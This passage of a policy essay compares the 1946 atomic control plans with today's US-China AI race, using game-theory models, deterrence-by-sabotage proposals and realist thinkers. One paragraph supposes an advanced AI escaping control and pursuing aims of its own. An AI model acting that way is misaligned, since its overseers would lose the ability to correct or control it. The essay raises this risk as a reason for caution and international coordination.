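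The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did little better, and its forecast became less accurate with further study. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the evidence they had discounted. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal, and it could have supported production of up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts thought this impossible because pre-war geological surveys showed too little Soviet ore, but the Soviets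 were mining poorer ore, some of it only 1 or 2% uranium.

The uranium policy had some effect. Gordin thinks the shortage of ore significantly hampered the Soviet project, as did damaged industry. But Groves and nearly everyone else failed to allow for Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished country to pay for the bomb. Denying a rival a scarce material can delay its program, but American officials had counted on a much longer delay than they got.

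Secrecy also hid how thin American supremacy was. A January 1946 war plan named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven. The officers who drew up such plans did not know the size of the stockpile.

None of this proves that primacy was the wrong choice in 1946. The United States kept a large lead in weapons for years after the Soviet test, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in war. But Groves's policy did not produce the long period without a nuclear-armed rival that he had promised.

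### Primacy in AI

The best-known argument for primacy in AI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power, so he thinks the United States must build it before China does. He also argues that a lead makes safety easier. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Washington could then set up an international safety regime from that position of strength.

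Aschenbrenner thus accepts much of the case for international control but wants American victory first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a related "entente strategy" in 2024. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a coalition with superior AI-enabled forces.

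In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, has long warned that rivalry between a rising power and an established one often ends in war, but he still advises Americans that "the United States can compete—and win".

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without doing more damage than Americans could bear. The American government would have to use its lead to work on safety, although the current administration has shown little concern about alignment. And Americans would have to trust their own leaders with the power they had feared China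 would gain. Aschenbrenner worries that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and that could also happen in the United States if it held a monopoly on the technology.

The lead also has to be long enough to be useful. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said the American lead over China could be three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. Critics add that a rival might erase the lead overnight by stealing the system.

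### How much safety a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of the tradeoff between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*, written in 2013, when a race to advanced AI was still largely hypothetical. In the model, several teams compete, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down but makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster if the team wins.

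Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's ability. Let *d* be the leader's advantage, as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. Let *e* be the hostility between the teams, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind whether it or its rival wins safely, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The leader can then take a level of care equal to *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful than that, its rival would prefer to cut corners and overtake it.

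Suppose full precautions would take twelve months. The table shows the chance of disaster when the leader is as careful as it can be without losing its lead.

| Length of the lead | Hostility of 0.5 | Hostility of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 0% | 50% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

On this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead allows more safety, but halving the hostility helps as much as doubling the lead. With a hostility of 1, the leader can give up no more than its lead to be careful. If the teams are less hostile, it can give up more, because the rival would rather let a careful leader win than win recklessly. A policy that lengthened the lead by 50% while doubling the hostility would make disaster more likely.

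Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger tends to rise with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, can rise when teams know more about one another's abilities. Their model leaves out agreements, theft and war, and assumes that safety efforts work.

### Two versions of the race

A simpler game shows why sensible people can disagree about racing. Two governments each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a government, coming second is worth 20, and catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, each gets 70. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

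Suppose racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, whether one government races or both do. A lone racer expects 90% of 100, or 90. If both race, each would get 60 on average without a catastrophe, so each expects 90% of 60, or 54. Now suppose the risk is 40% with one racer and 50% with two.

| Risk of catastrophe | A government's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
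|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 70 | 18 |
| 10% | Race | 90 | 54 |
| 40% or 50% | Hold back | 70 | 12 |
| 40% or 50% | Race | 60 | 30 |

With a 10% risk, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 54 each, although each would get 70 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something else punishes cheating.

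With the higher risks, a government does best to copy its rival. If the rival holds back, it gets 70 by holding back too and 60 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 30 by racing too and 12 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Neither government now wants to cheat on an agreement the other is keeping, but each may still race out of fear that the other will.

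If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 70*t* + 12(1 − *t*) and racing is worth 60*t* + 30(1 − *t*). Holding back is better only if *t* is above about 64%. If the risks were 60% with one racer and 70% with two, the threshold would be 25%. A government that takes the danger more seriously therefore needs less trust in its rival for holding back to make sense.

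Persuading only one government of the danger, however, would not be enough to stop the race. A government that puts the risk at 10% will race whatever happens. If its rival knows this, the rival's best reply is to race as well, even if it puts the risk at 40 or 50%.

A government also has less reason to race when winning is worth less. If winning is worth 100, a government prefers to hold back alongside its rival once the risk from a lone racer passes 30%. If winning is worth only 80, the threshold falls to 12.5%. People who share Fearon's doubt that AI could defeat a nuclear power should therefore be more willing to hold back, even if they think the danger is modest.

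These payoffs are illustrative and leave out any risk from mutual restraint itself. Someone who expects a secret project or a third country to build superintelligence anyway would value mutual restraint at much less than 70. If they valued it at 55, racing would again be better whatever the rival did, even with the higher risks.

### The case against racing

Researchers have used both games to describe the real contest. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon present it as the first, a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that it is closer to the second, which they call a trust dilemma.

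Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. Supporters of racing generally believe superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that is about to lose has a strong motive to attack first. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and it would give whoever commanded it enormous power at home.

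This is a good argument against anyone who expects decisive superintelligence and an easy victory, but it is weaker against someone who expects the rival not to notice in time. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. A supporter of primacy could hope to win while the other side was still sceptical, but the rival would have to remain unaware of the threat throughout a very large and visible construction programme.

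In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that winning is worth less than racers suppose and restraint is worth more. They question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely, and argue that cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

Both of them joined Rendall in writing an October 2026 paper that sets out a triple risk: the United States could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of AI altogether. The first risk alone is a weak argument against racing, because a supporter of primacy can reply that a country that doesn't race may be even more likely to lose. The argument works only if the rival would hold back if the United States didn't race.

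The second risk is more troubling for realists because it comes from the balance of power they care about. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but AI capability is harder to measure, and tests of AI systems are often misleading. Two governments might therefore go to war, each believing it was the stronger. A race could also encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state losing ground in AI might be tempted to do something similar. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own.

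The third risk is loss of control, in which an AGI might pursue aims of its own. This risk has no close parallel in the atomic race, since a state that built the hydrogen bomb first did not face it. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so the most reckless developer may win the race. Secrecy would add to the danger by keeping outsiders from finding mistakes, as it kept them from finding the error in Groves's forecast.

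Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the risk that one careless developer decides the outcome for everyone. They think it has a hopeful counterpart, because a single country that learned how to align advanced AI could share the method, and others would have reason to adopt it. A leading country could therefore combine some primacy with some cooperation. It might keep its best systems secret and still publish its safety research, although safety research is not always easy to separate from the systems themselves.

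### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect China to respond before it succeeds. They propose using that response as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked.

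The proposal takes anarchy as given and needs no world authority, so it should appeal to realists. It is also meant to solve a problem with primacy, which is that the country in second place can only catch up or attack. A known threat of limited sabotage might persuade both sides to stop short of the most dangerous projects.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work the way nuclear deterrence does. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue this in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A dangerous training run may look like an ordinary one, while a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Sabotage might also only delay the run, which is a weaker threat than the destruction of the attacker's cities. Destroying a superpower's AI facilities might itself require nuclear weapons, as described earlier.

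A government considering an attack on a rival's project would have to weigh the danger of being dominated by the rival against the danger of nuclear war. Suppose it regards domination as no worse than nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, *r* the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *q* the chance that an attack would lead to nuclear war. Attacking makes sense only if *pr* is greater than *q*. If an attack has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, the government should wait until it is more than 20% sure that it would otherwise be dominated. By then the rival might be well into an intelligence explosion, leaving little time to act.

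Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But they think either country might risk war if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threat that becomes believable only at the last moment is a poor deterrent and could cause a war.

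David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has examined what would have to change for the scheme to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Governments would at least need to know what counted as a forbidden project and be able to detect one early. Agreeing on how to do both is a large part of what an international treaty would do. Sabotage might then help enforce such a treaty, but it would be a risky substitute for one.

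### Whether China is racing

In a stag hunt, racing makes sense if the rival is racing and is wasteful otherwise, so the case for American primacy in AI depends heavily on what China is trying to do.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) writes that they want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Companies' spending plans fit this description. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

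Official documents suggest the same. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably require.

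American claims about a Chinese race have sometimes been self-serving. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, argues that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race almost entirely by themselves. These sceptical accounts are not independent, because Transformer's article draws on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and also quotes Chan.

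There is also evidence that China is racing to build advanced AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and its armed forces have long wanted to use AI. Chan himself describes China's drive to make its own advanced chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Edelman agrees with Chan that talk of a race is too simple, but in the Brookings discussion he said that racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China" and more of a rationalisation for policy in the United States.

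China's low spending is also ambiguous, because a country that lacks the means to race may look just like one that doesn't want to. Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency and practical uses partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage explains most of the difference, China could change course once it had enough chips.

The intelligence failures of the 1940s are a reason to be cautious in judging China's intentions. American analysts judged the Soviet atomic programme mainly by its apparent lack of resources and overlooked the government's determination to succeed. A Chinese superintelligence project would be easier to detect in one respect, because large data centres are hard to hide, but foreigners cannot see what the computers inside are used for. The public evidence suggests that China was not racing to superintelligence in 2026.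 It tells us much less about what China would do if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and would be decisive.

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chan thinks these controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, as the uranium monopoly slowed the Soviet bomb. They have also made self-sufficiency an urgent aim for China. Before 2023 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had at least 90% of the Chinese market, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. The controls may therefore give the United States a longer lead now but a stronger competitor later.

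The United States has not been racing consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Some American officials expect to win by getting the rest of the world to use American technology, and do not think AGI is close. But governments also react to what their rivals announce. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". When it came out, Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

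## Realists who supported international control

Realism does not have to lead to primacy. Some of the best-known realists of the twentieth century agreed that states seek power because nobody else will protect them. They then asked what follows when no state can protect its people from a new weapon.

### A state that cannot protect its people

John Herz, a German-born political scientist who coined the term "security dilemma", saw the state as a unit that protects the people inside it. In the Middle Ages, people sheltered behind the walls of castles and towns. After gunpowder broke those walls, larger states protected people with frontier fortresses and standing armies. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) pointed out that gunpowder had once caused the same kind of despair as the atomic bomb, and that a sixteenth-century Italian poet had called gunpowder a device of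 the devil for ruining the human race.

Aircraft could fly over the frontier. Herz quoted Benjamin Franklin, who saw an early balloon flight in Paris in 1783 and asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard his whole country against "ten thousand men descending from the clouds". Bombers weakened the protection that the state provided, and in Herz's view nuclear weapons nearly ended it. By 1957, he wrote, the meaning and function of the sovereign state had "become doubtful".

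This argument doesn't depend on faith in human brotherhood. If people support states for protection, they have a reason to want something else once states can't provide it. But the argument has a gap. In the gunpowder era, kings who could afford cannon had a strong interest in building larger states, and they often did so by conquest. No government today stands to gain in the same way from a world authority, and trying to create one by conquest would mean nuclear war.

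Herz did not expect a world state soon. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959) he recommended a holding operation, in which the superpowers would reduce the danger by accommodating each other. He hoped people would meanwhile come to see survival as a shared interest. In 1968 he conceded that he had announced the end of the territorial state too early. Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) group him with Bertrand Russell and two others as "nuclear realists", who understood the implications of the hydrogen bomb sooner than most of their contemporaries.

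### Morgenthau and the world state

Hans Morgenthau, another émigré from Germany, wrote *Politics Among Nations* (1948), the textbook from which generations of American students learned realism. By 1966 he too was arguing that technology had made the nation-state obsolete, because the state could no longer protect its members' lives.

Morgenthau also wrote in 1975 that, because of the bomb, more military power no longer necessarily brought more political power. A threat of total destruction can work against a country that cannot reply in kind, but it is hard to use against one that can. He objected on moral grounds as well. In a 1961 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk (2018), he argued that a sacrificial death has meaning only if the person who dies chooses it, and nuclear war would kill millions who had made no such choice.

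Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* traces how Morgenthau slowly came to the idea of a world state. In 1947 Morgenthau warned that a world state could be a "totalitarian monster", and he later toyed with strategies for limited nuclear war. In 1957 he told a Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament would amount to setting up a world government. By 1960 he had concluded that the danger of nuclear war pointed to "the abolition of international relations itself", with all countries merged into one state that held the most destructive weapons.

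He thought disarmament required world government because countries could cheat. If every other country had given up its nuclear weapons, a country that had hidden ten could dictate to the rest. Each government would therefore refuse to disarm unless it was nearly certain that the others had, and only a body able to search everywhere and compel obedience could provide that assurance. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made the same argument in 1946, saying that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough.

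The problem is much less severe for agreements that let countries keep some weapons. If two countries keep 1,000 warheads each, hiding another ten gives the cheating country only 1% more. Morgenthau's reasoning therefore shows that complete disarmament needs something close to a world government, but not that every form of international control does. He supported more limited arms control himself.

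Morgenthau did not campaign for a world state, however. In *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, Speer (1968) summarises his view that permanent peace needs a world state, which needs a world community, which cannot form until wise diplomacy has eased the conflicts between governments. Morgenthau applied the philosopher John Stuart Mill's test that a new form of government will work only if people are willing to accept it, do what is needed to preserve it and carry out the duties it imposes. He concluded that people were not willing to do any of these for a world government. Speer doubted that Mill would have agreed, and pointed to opinion polls in which support for a world government strong enough to keep the peace ranged from a large minority to a substantial majority.

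Such polls are weak evidence, because favouring world government in an interview is much easier than accepting orders that a rival country has helped to write. Speer's other complaint is more serious. According to the review essay *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* (2012), he thought Morgenthau had confused two theories by describing states as driven by a lust for power and then expecting diplomacy to turn them gradually into a community.

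Morgenthau's view of power makes this less of a contradiction than it looks. Lebow, in *Hans J. Morgenthau*, explains that he saw power as a relationship between minds, with weapons only one part of it. He thought the European balance of power had kept order for long periods because rulers shared values and recognised one another's right to exist. Leaders' beliefs could therefore change how states behaved. In his view, peace between the superpowers depended on their leaders putting common survival above unilateral advantage. By 1972, after relations had improved, he was cautiously optimistic.

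His record is still uneven. In the late 1950s, around the time he was deciding that nuclear war made a world state necessary, he sharply criticised President Eisenhower for being too averse to war, according to the same review essay.

### Scheuerman's and Craig's readings

Two modern scholars have revived interest in this side of realism, and they draw different lessons from it. In *The Realist Case for Global Reform*, Scheuerman (2011) describes Carr, Herz, Morgenthau and Niebuhr as "progressive realists". A year earlier, in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, he argued that they saw a world state as a desirable long-term goal, provided reformers could also build the "supranational society" it would need. He wrote that realists who now dismiss all such reform as utopian betray their own tradition. According to Sørensen's (2013) review of the book, Scheuerman's complaint is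 that textbooks misrepresent what these thinkers believed.

Craig is less hopeful. His earlier book, *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), describes how Niebuhr, Morgenthau and Waltz tried to reconcile realism, which accepts war as a normal instrument of states, with weapons that could make war suicidal. He believes that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war can reliably prevent nuclear war, and that the states concerned would refuse to join one that a single country dominated.

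Craig uses the same reasoning against Deudney, who wants states to bind one another without creating a ruler above them. Someone would have to disarm the nuclear powers and stop them from rearming, and Craig argues that only the United States could do it. Russia and China would then see the arrangement as American rule, much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. The United States could wait for them to become liberal democracies, which may never happen, or try to gain enough nuclear superiority to coerce them, which might start the war Deudney's arrangement was meant to prevent.

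This is a strong objection to any plan that asks rivals to disarm under one country's supervision. It is also a problem for Craig's own solution, which has to overcome the same distrust and asks states to give up even more. Scheuerman's gradual approach at least offers states something to do first. But Craig's point about Deudney applies here too: someone who says the danger is urgent cannot also be content to wait for a world society.

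### Waltz and deterrence

Waltz started from the same danger and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he had written that wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent" them. By 1981 he thought nuclear weapons did prevent war, at least between countries that had them. E-International Relations quotes his later view that "with more nuclear states the world will have a promising future".

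Waltz's argument rests on what leaders can foresee. Before 1945 a government that started a war might reasonably hope to win, and many governments misjudged their chances. In a war between nuclear powers, even a reckless leader should see, without precise calculation, that the country might be destroyed. A state doesn't need to shield its cities if it can deter anyone from attacking them, so Waltz could deny that the state had lost its purpose and argue that deterrence made continued anarchy tolerable.

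Herz had already described a weakness in this reasoning in a 1957 footnote. If each side is rational but cannot be sure that the other is, each must allow for an irrational attack and for the other side's fear of one. Soon each government is acting on what it believes the other believes about its own beliefs, and Herz doubted that anyone could calculate sanely on that basis. He also asked what would happen once more than two powers were involved. The political scientist Scott Sagan later added that military organisations have accidents and follow routines that no rational leader would choose.

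Much of the dispute depends on how high the yearly risk of nuclear war is. At 0.01% a year, the risk would add up to only about 1% over a century, and few people would create a world state to remove it. At the 1% a year used in earlier examples, Morgenthau's conclusion would be much easier to accept. Waltz's argument also applies only partly to AI, because governments can deter attacks but not accidents, and loss of control might begin with an accident.

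### Desirable and attainable

These realists disagreed about whether international control would be desirable and whether states could attain it.

| Realist | Would far-reaching control be desirable? | Was it attainable? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niebuhr, 1945 | Yes | Not for decades | Make the effort anyway |
| Morgenthau, about 1960 | Yes, a world state was the only lasting solution | Not until the superpowers had settled their rivalry | Diplomacy and limited arms control |
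| Herz, about 1959 | Yes, in the long run | Not yet | A holding operation |
| Waltz, from 1981 | No, deterrence was enough | No | Keep nuclear weapons and worry less about their spread |
| Craig | Yes | Not while one state would dominate it | None that he thinks rivals would accept |

Realist critics are wrong to treat the failure of past plans for international control as proof that control would be bad, just as it would be wrong to conclude that control is attainable because the danger is great. If Morgenthau was right, control could be both necessary and unattainable, and he saw this as a tragedy rather than a reason for complacency.

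Whether international control is attainable can also change. Morgenthau thought the obstacle was the Cold War. It ended in 1991 and no world state followed, so ending it was clearly not enough. But the two superpowers did agree to much deeper cuts in their arsenals than before, which suggests that he was right to connect disarmament with political settlement.

### Realists in the government of 1946

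In their study of the atomic plans, Zaidi and Dafoe find that realists were a minority of the influential people who backed international control, but an important one because they held powerful posts. Even Groves sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter forwarding the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

They had several reasons, few of which required them to think that control would work:

- The policy was popular, so supporting it brought public credit.
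- If the talks failed, they could blame the Soviet Union.
- Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department, where Congress could not take it over.
- Some believed that Baruch's terms conceded as much as the United States safely could. If Moscow refused, the country would still have its lead in atomic weapons.

An official could sincerely support a plan and still do little to make it succeed. Suppose the United States values an agreement on its own terms at 60 and no agreement at 55, but loses 5 if it is blamed for the failure. It should make the proposal even if Moscow is certain to refuse, because proposing leaves it with 55 and not proposing leaves it with 50. Now suppose a concession would guarantee Soviet acceptance but reduce the value of the agreement to 50. The United States should not make the concession, because it would get 55 without an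 agreement.

An official who expected the American monopoly to end within four years, and a dangerous arms race to follow, might value having no agreement at only 20, and so should make the concession. The forecasts of a twenty-year monopoly therefore gave the supporters of control less reason to compromise, as well as encouraging the advocates of primacy.

Historians now think that Baruch was at most weakly committed to international control. Truman is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe think the idea attracted him in early 1946, but that he lost interest by the middle of the year as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet policy. Craig is harsher. He says the White House had already shelved the idea for fear of Soviet cheating, and that Truman then turned to Baruch to avoid being blamed for its failure.

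Stimson was a realist who moved in the other direction. In December 1944 he told Roosevelt not to share atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as freer government inside the Soviet Union. By July 1945 he wanted to make such reforms a condition of any cooperation. In September he dropped the condition and proposed his pact, because he had decided that Moscow would never agree and that the bomb was more dangerous than he had thought. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that his coming retirement may have helped, because he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. They advise people who want ambitious policies to look for officials who are about to leave office. But such officials cannot defend a policy for long, and Stimson retired the same month he proposed the pact.

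Some people stopped supporting international control for reasons other than cynicism. Oppenheimer had done more than almost anyone to design the American plan, but by mid-1947 he was asking Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to withdraw from the talks. Idealists also gave up, though they generally took longer.

### Kissinger and Allison on AI

Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy under two presidents in the 1970s, is the most famous realist to have supported arms control for AI. Before he entered government, he believed that a nuclear war could be kept limited, and wanted "realistic arms control instead of utopian disarmament" (Gyamba, 2026). In office he helped negotiate SALT. In 2007 he went further and joined three other veterans of American security policy in calling for a world free of nuclear weapons.

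In October 2023, weeks before he died, Kissinger and Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. They thought unconstrained AI could have catastrophic consequences, and that the United States and China had a brief opportunity to set limits because no other country could yet train the most advanced systems. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the risks in person and set up a group of American and Chinese experts. In the longer run, they favoured formal negotiations and an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

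Kissinger and Allison also rejected more radical proposals, including a pause, the abolition of advanced AI and control by a global authority. They argued that these proposals repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear age because great powers would not cede sovereignty or give up a technology that a rival might use against them. They thus accepted the realist argument against strong international control but still supported a weaker form. Allison's view that America can "compete—and win" is consistent with this, since the superpowers competed throughout the Cold War while they negotiated limits on their weapons.

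Some of what they wanted proved possible. Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI at their meeting in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the statement limited the development of AI.

Other writers have since applied realist ideas in different ways. Chesterman observes that realists now commonly describe AI as an arms race between the West and a rising China. Eric Schmidt, who wrote two books on AI with Kissinger, later co-wrote the 2025 proposal for deterrence by sabotage. That proposal is closer to Waltz because it relies on fear of retaliation to restrain rivals. In 2026, by contrast, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung appealed to the balance of power to argue against racing.

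## Why the atomic plans failed and what that shows

Kissinger and Allison rejected a global authority for AI partly because similar ideas had failed in the nuclear age. Advocates of international control find the same episode encouraging, because the only country that then had the bomb made such control its official policy. The lesson either side can draw depends on why the talks failed, which historians still dispute.

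### Stalin's bomb

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think he was unlikely to agree to any form of international control. He did not seem to fear the bomb or an arms race, and he expected to catch up with the Americans or compensate with larger conventional forces.

Soviet diplomats had little freedom over atomic policy, so Stalin's correspondence is especially valuable evidence. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1946. That October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, complained that it was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested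 calling for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later, asking only that inspection of general arms reductions be kept separate, because it would be temporary and atomic inspection would be permanent.

Holloway warns that Stalin and Molotov may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable, though these cables alone might suggest that Stalin was moving towards one. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a coherent counterproposal would help him do so. This reading fits the reason Molotov gave Stalin for the change, which was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not address control.

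Holloway reports that forty years later Gromyko was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project. Gromyko thought Stalin also knew that Truman meant to keep American bombs. This is an old man's recollection, and it conveniently divides the blame between two governments. But Gromyko had conducted the talks on Stalin's behalf, and the Soviet crash programme supports his account.

Another explanation is that the terms were unfair. RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Skobel'tsyn had the same suspicion in 1946, when he wrote that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American.

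The evidence favours the view that Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, in which case no plan could have succeeded. A fairer plan might have succeeded if the terms had been the main problem. The evidence doesn't show that every Soviet leader would have made the same choice as Stalin.

### American commitment

American support was also weak, partly because officials expected a long monopoly on the bomb. The United States had also brought most of its soldiers home and could not defend Western Europe against a Soviet invasion with the forces that remained, so many officials thought they needed the bomb as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible. Others valued it as a source of diplomatic pressure. Gregg Herken took the title of his history of the period, *The Winning Weapon*, from this belief.

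Few American officials looked more than a decade ahead, and most felt sure of winning any arms race that began within that time. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could never deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. In 1948 Groves described the gap between American and Soviet industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

Historians disagree about how much damage Baruch did. OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, says that after months of negotiation he adopted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and made one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Herken, think he changed much more, including the order in which each country would reveal its secrets. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

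Baruch certainly made the plan harder for Moscow to accept, but the original was already hard to accept. When *Pravda* published the first detailed Soviet attack on his proposal, it asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had allowed that too, so presenting its plan more faithfully would not have removed the objection.

### The quarrels of 1946

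The consultants wrote their report while relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were rapidly getting worse. In February 1946 the press revealed that Soviet atomic spies had been working in Canada and the United States. The same month George Kennan, then a diplomat in Moscow, argued in his "Long Telegram" to Washington that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. In March the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The American and Soviet governments had already quarrelled over Poland, Romania and Germany, and Soviet pressure on Turkey soon added to American alarm. There are also signs that Truman hardened Soviet attitudes by cancelling lend-lease, the wartime aid programme.

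The spy scandal immediately strengthened the campaign for military control of atomic energy in the United States, and Truman bent to public opinion by refusing to support civilian control. Even scientists became less willing to campaign for international control, because of rumours that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Groves may have leaked the spy story, although other historians suspect the FBI. Groves later played down what the spies had achieved.

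It is less clear that spying changed American policy towards Moscow. Katherine Sibley, a historian of Soviet espionage, argues that it undermined trust, while Herken takes the opposite view.

*The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (Craig and Radchenko, 2008) reverses the usual order of cause and effect, arguing that the bomb itself pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards the Cold War. Craig and Radchenko say both governments saw that partial cooperation would protect no one and that they needed total cooperation, but that no two nations in history were less prepared for it. Skorobogatov, reviewing the book, remarks that any attempt to trace the Cold War to a single factor will invite criticism, but finds this one compelling.

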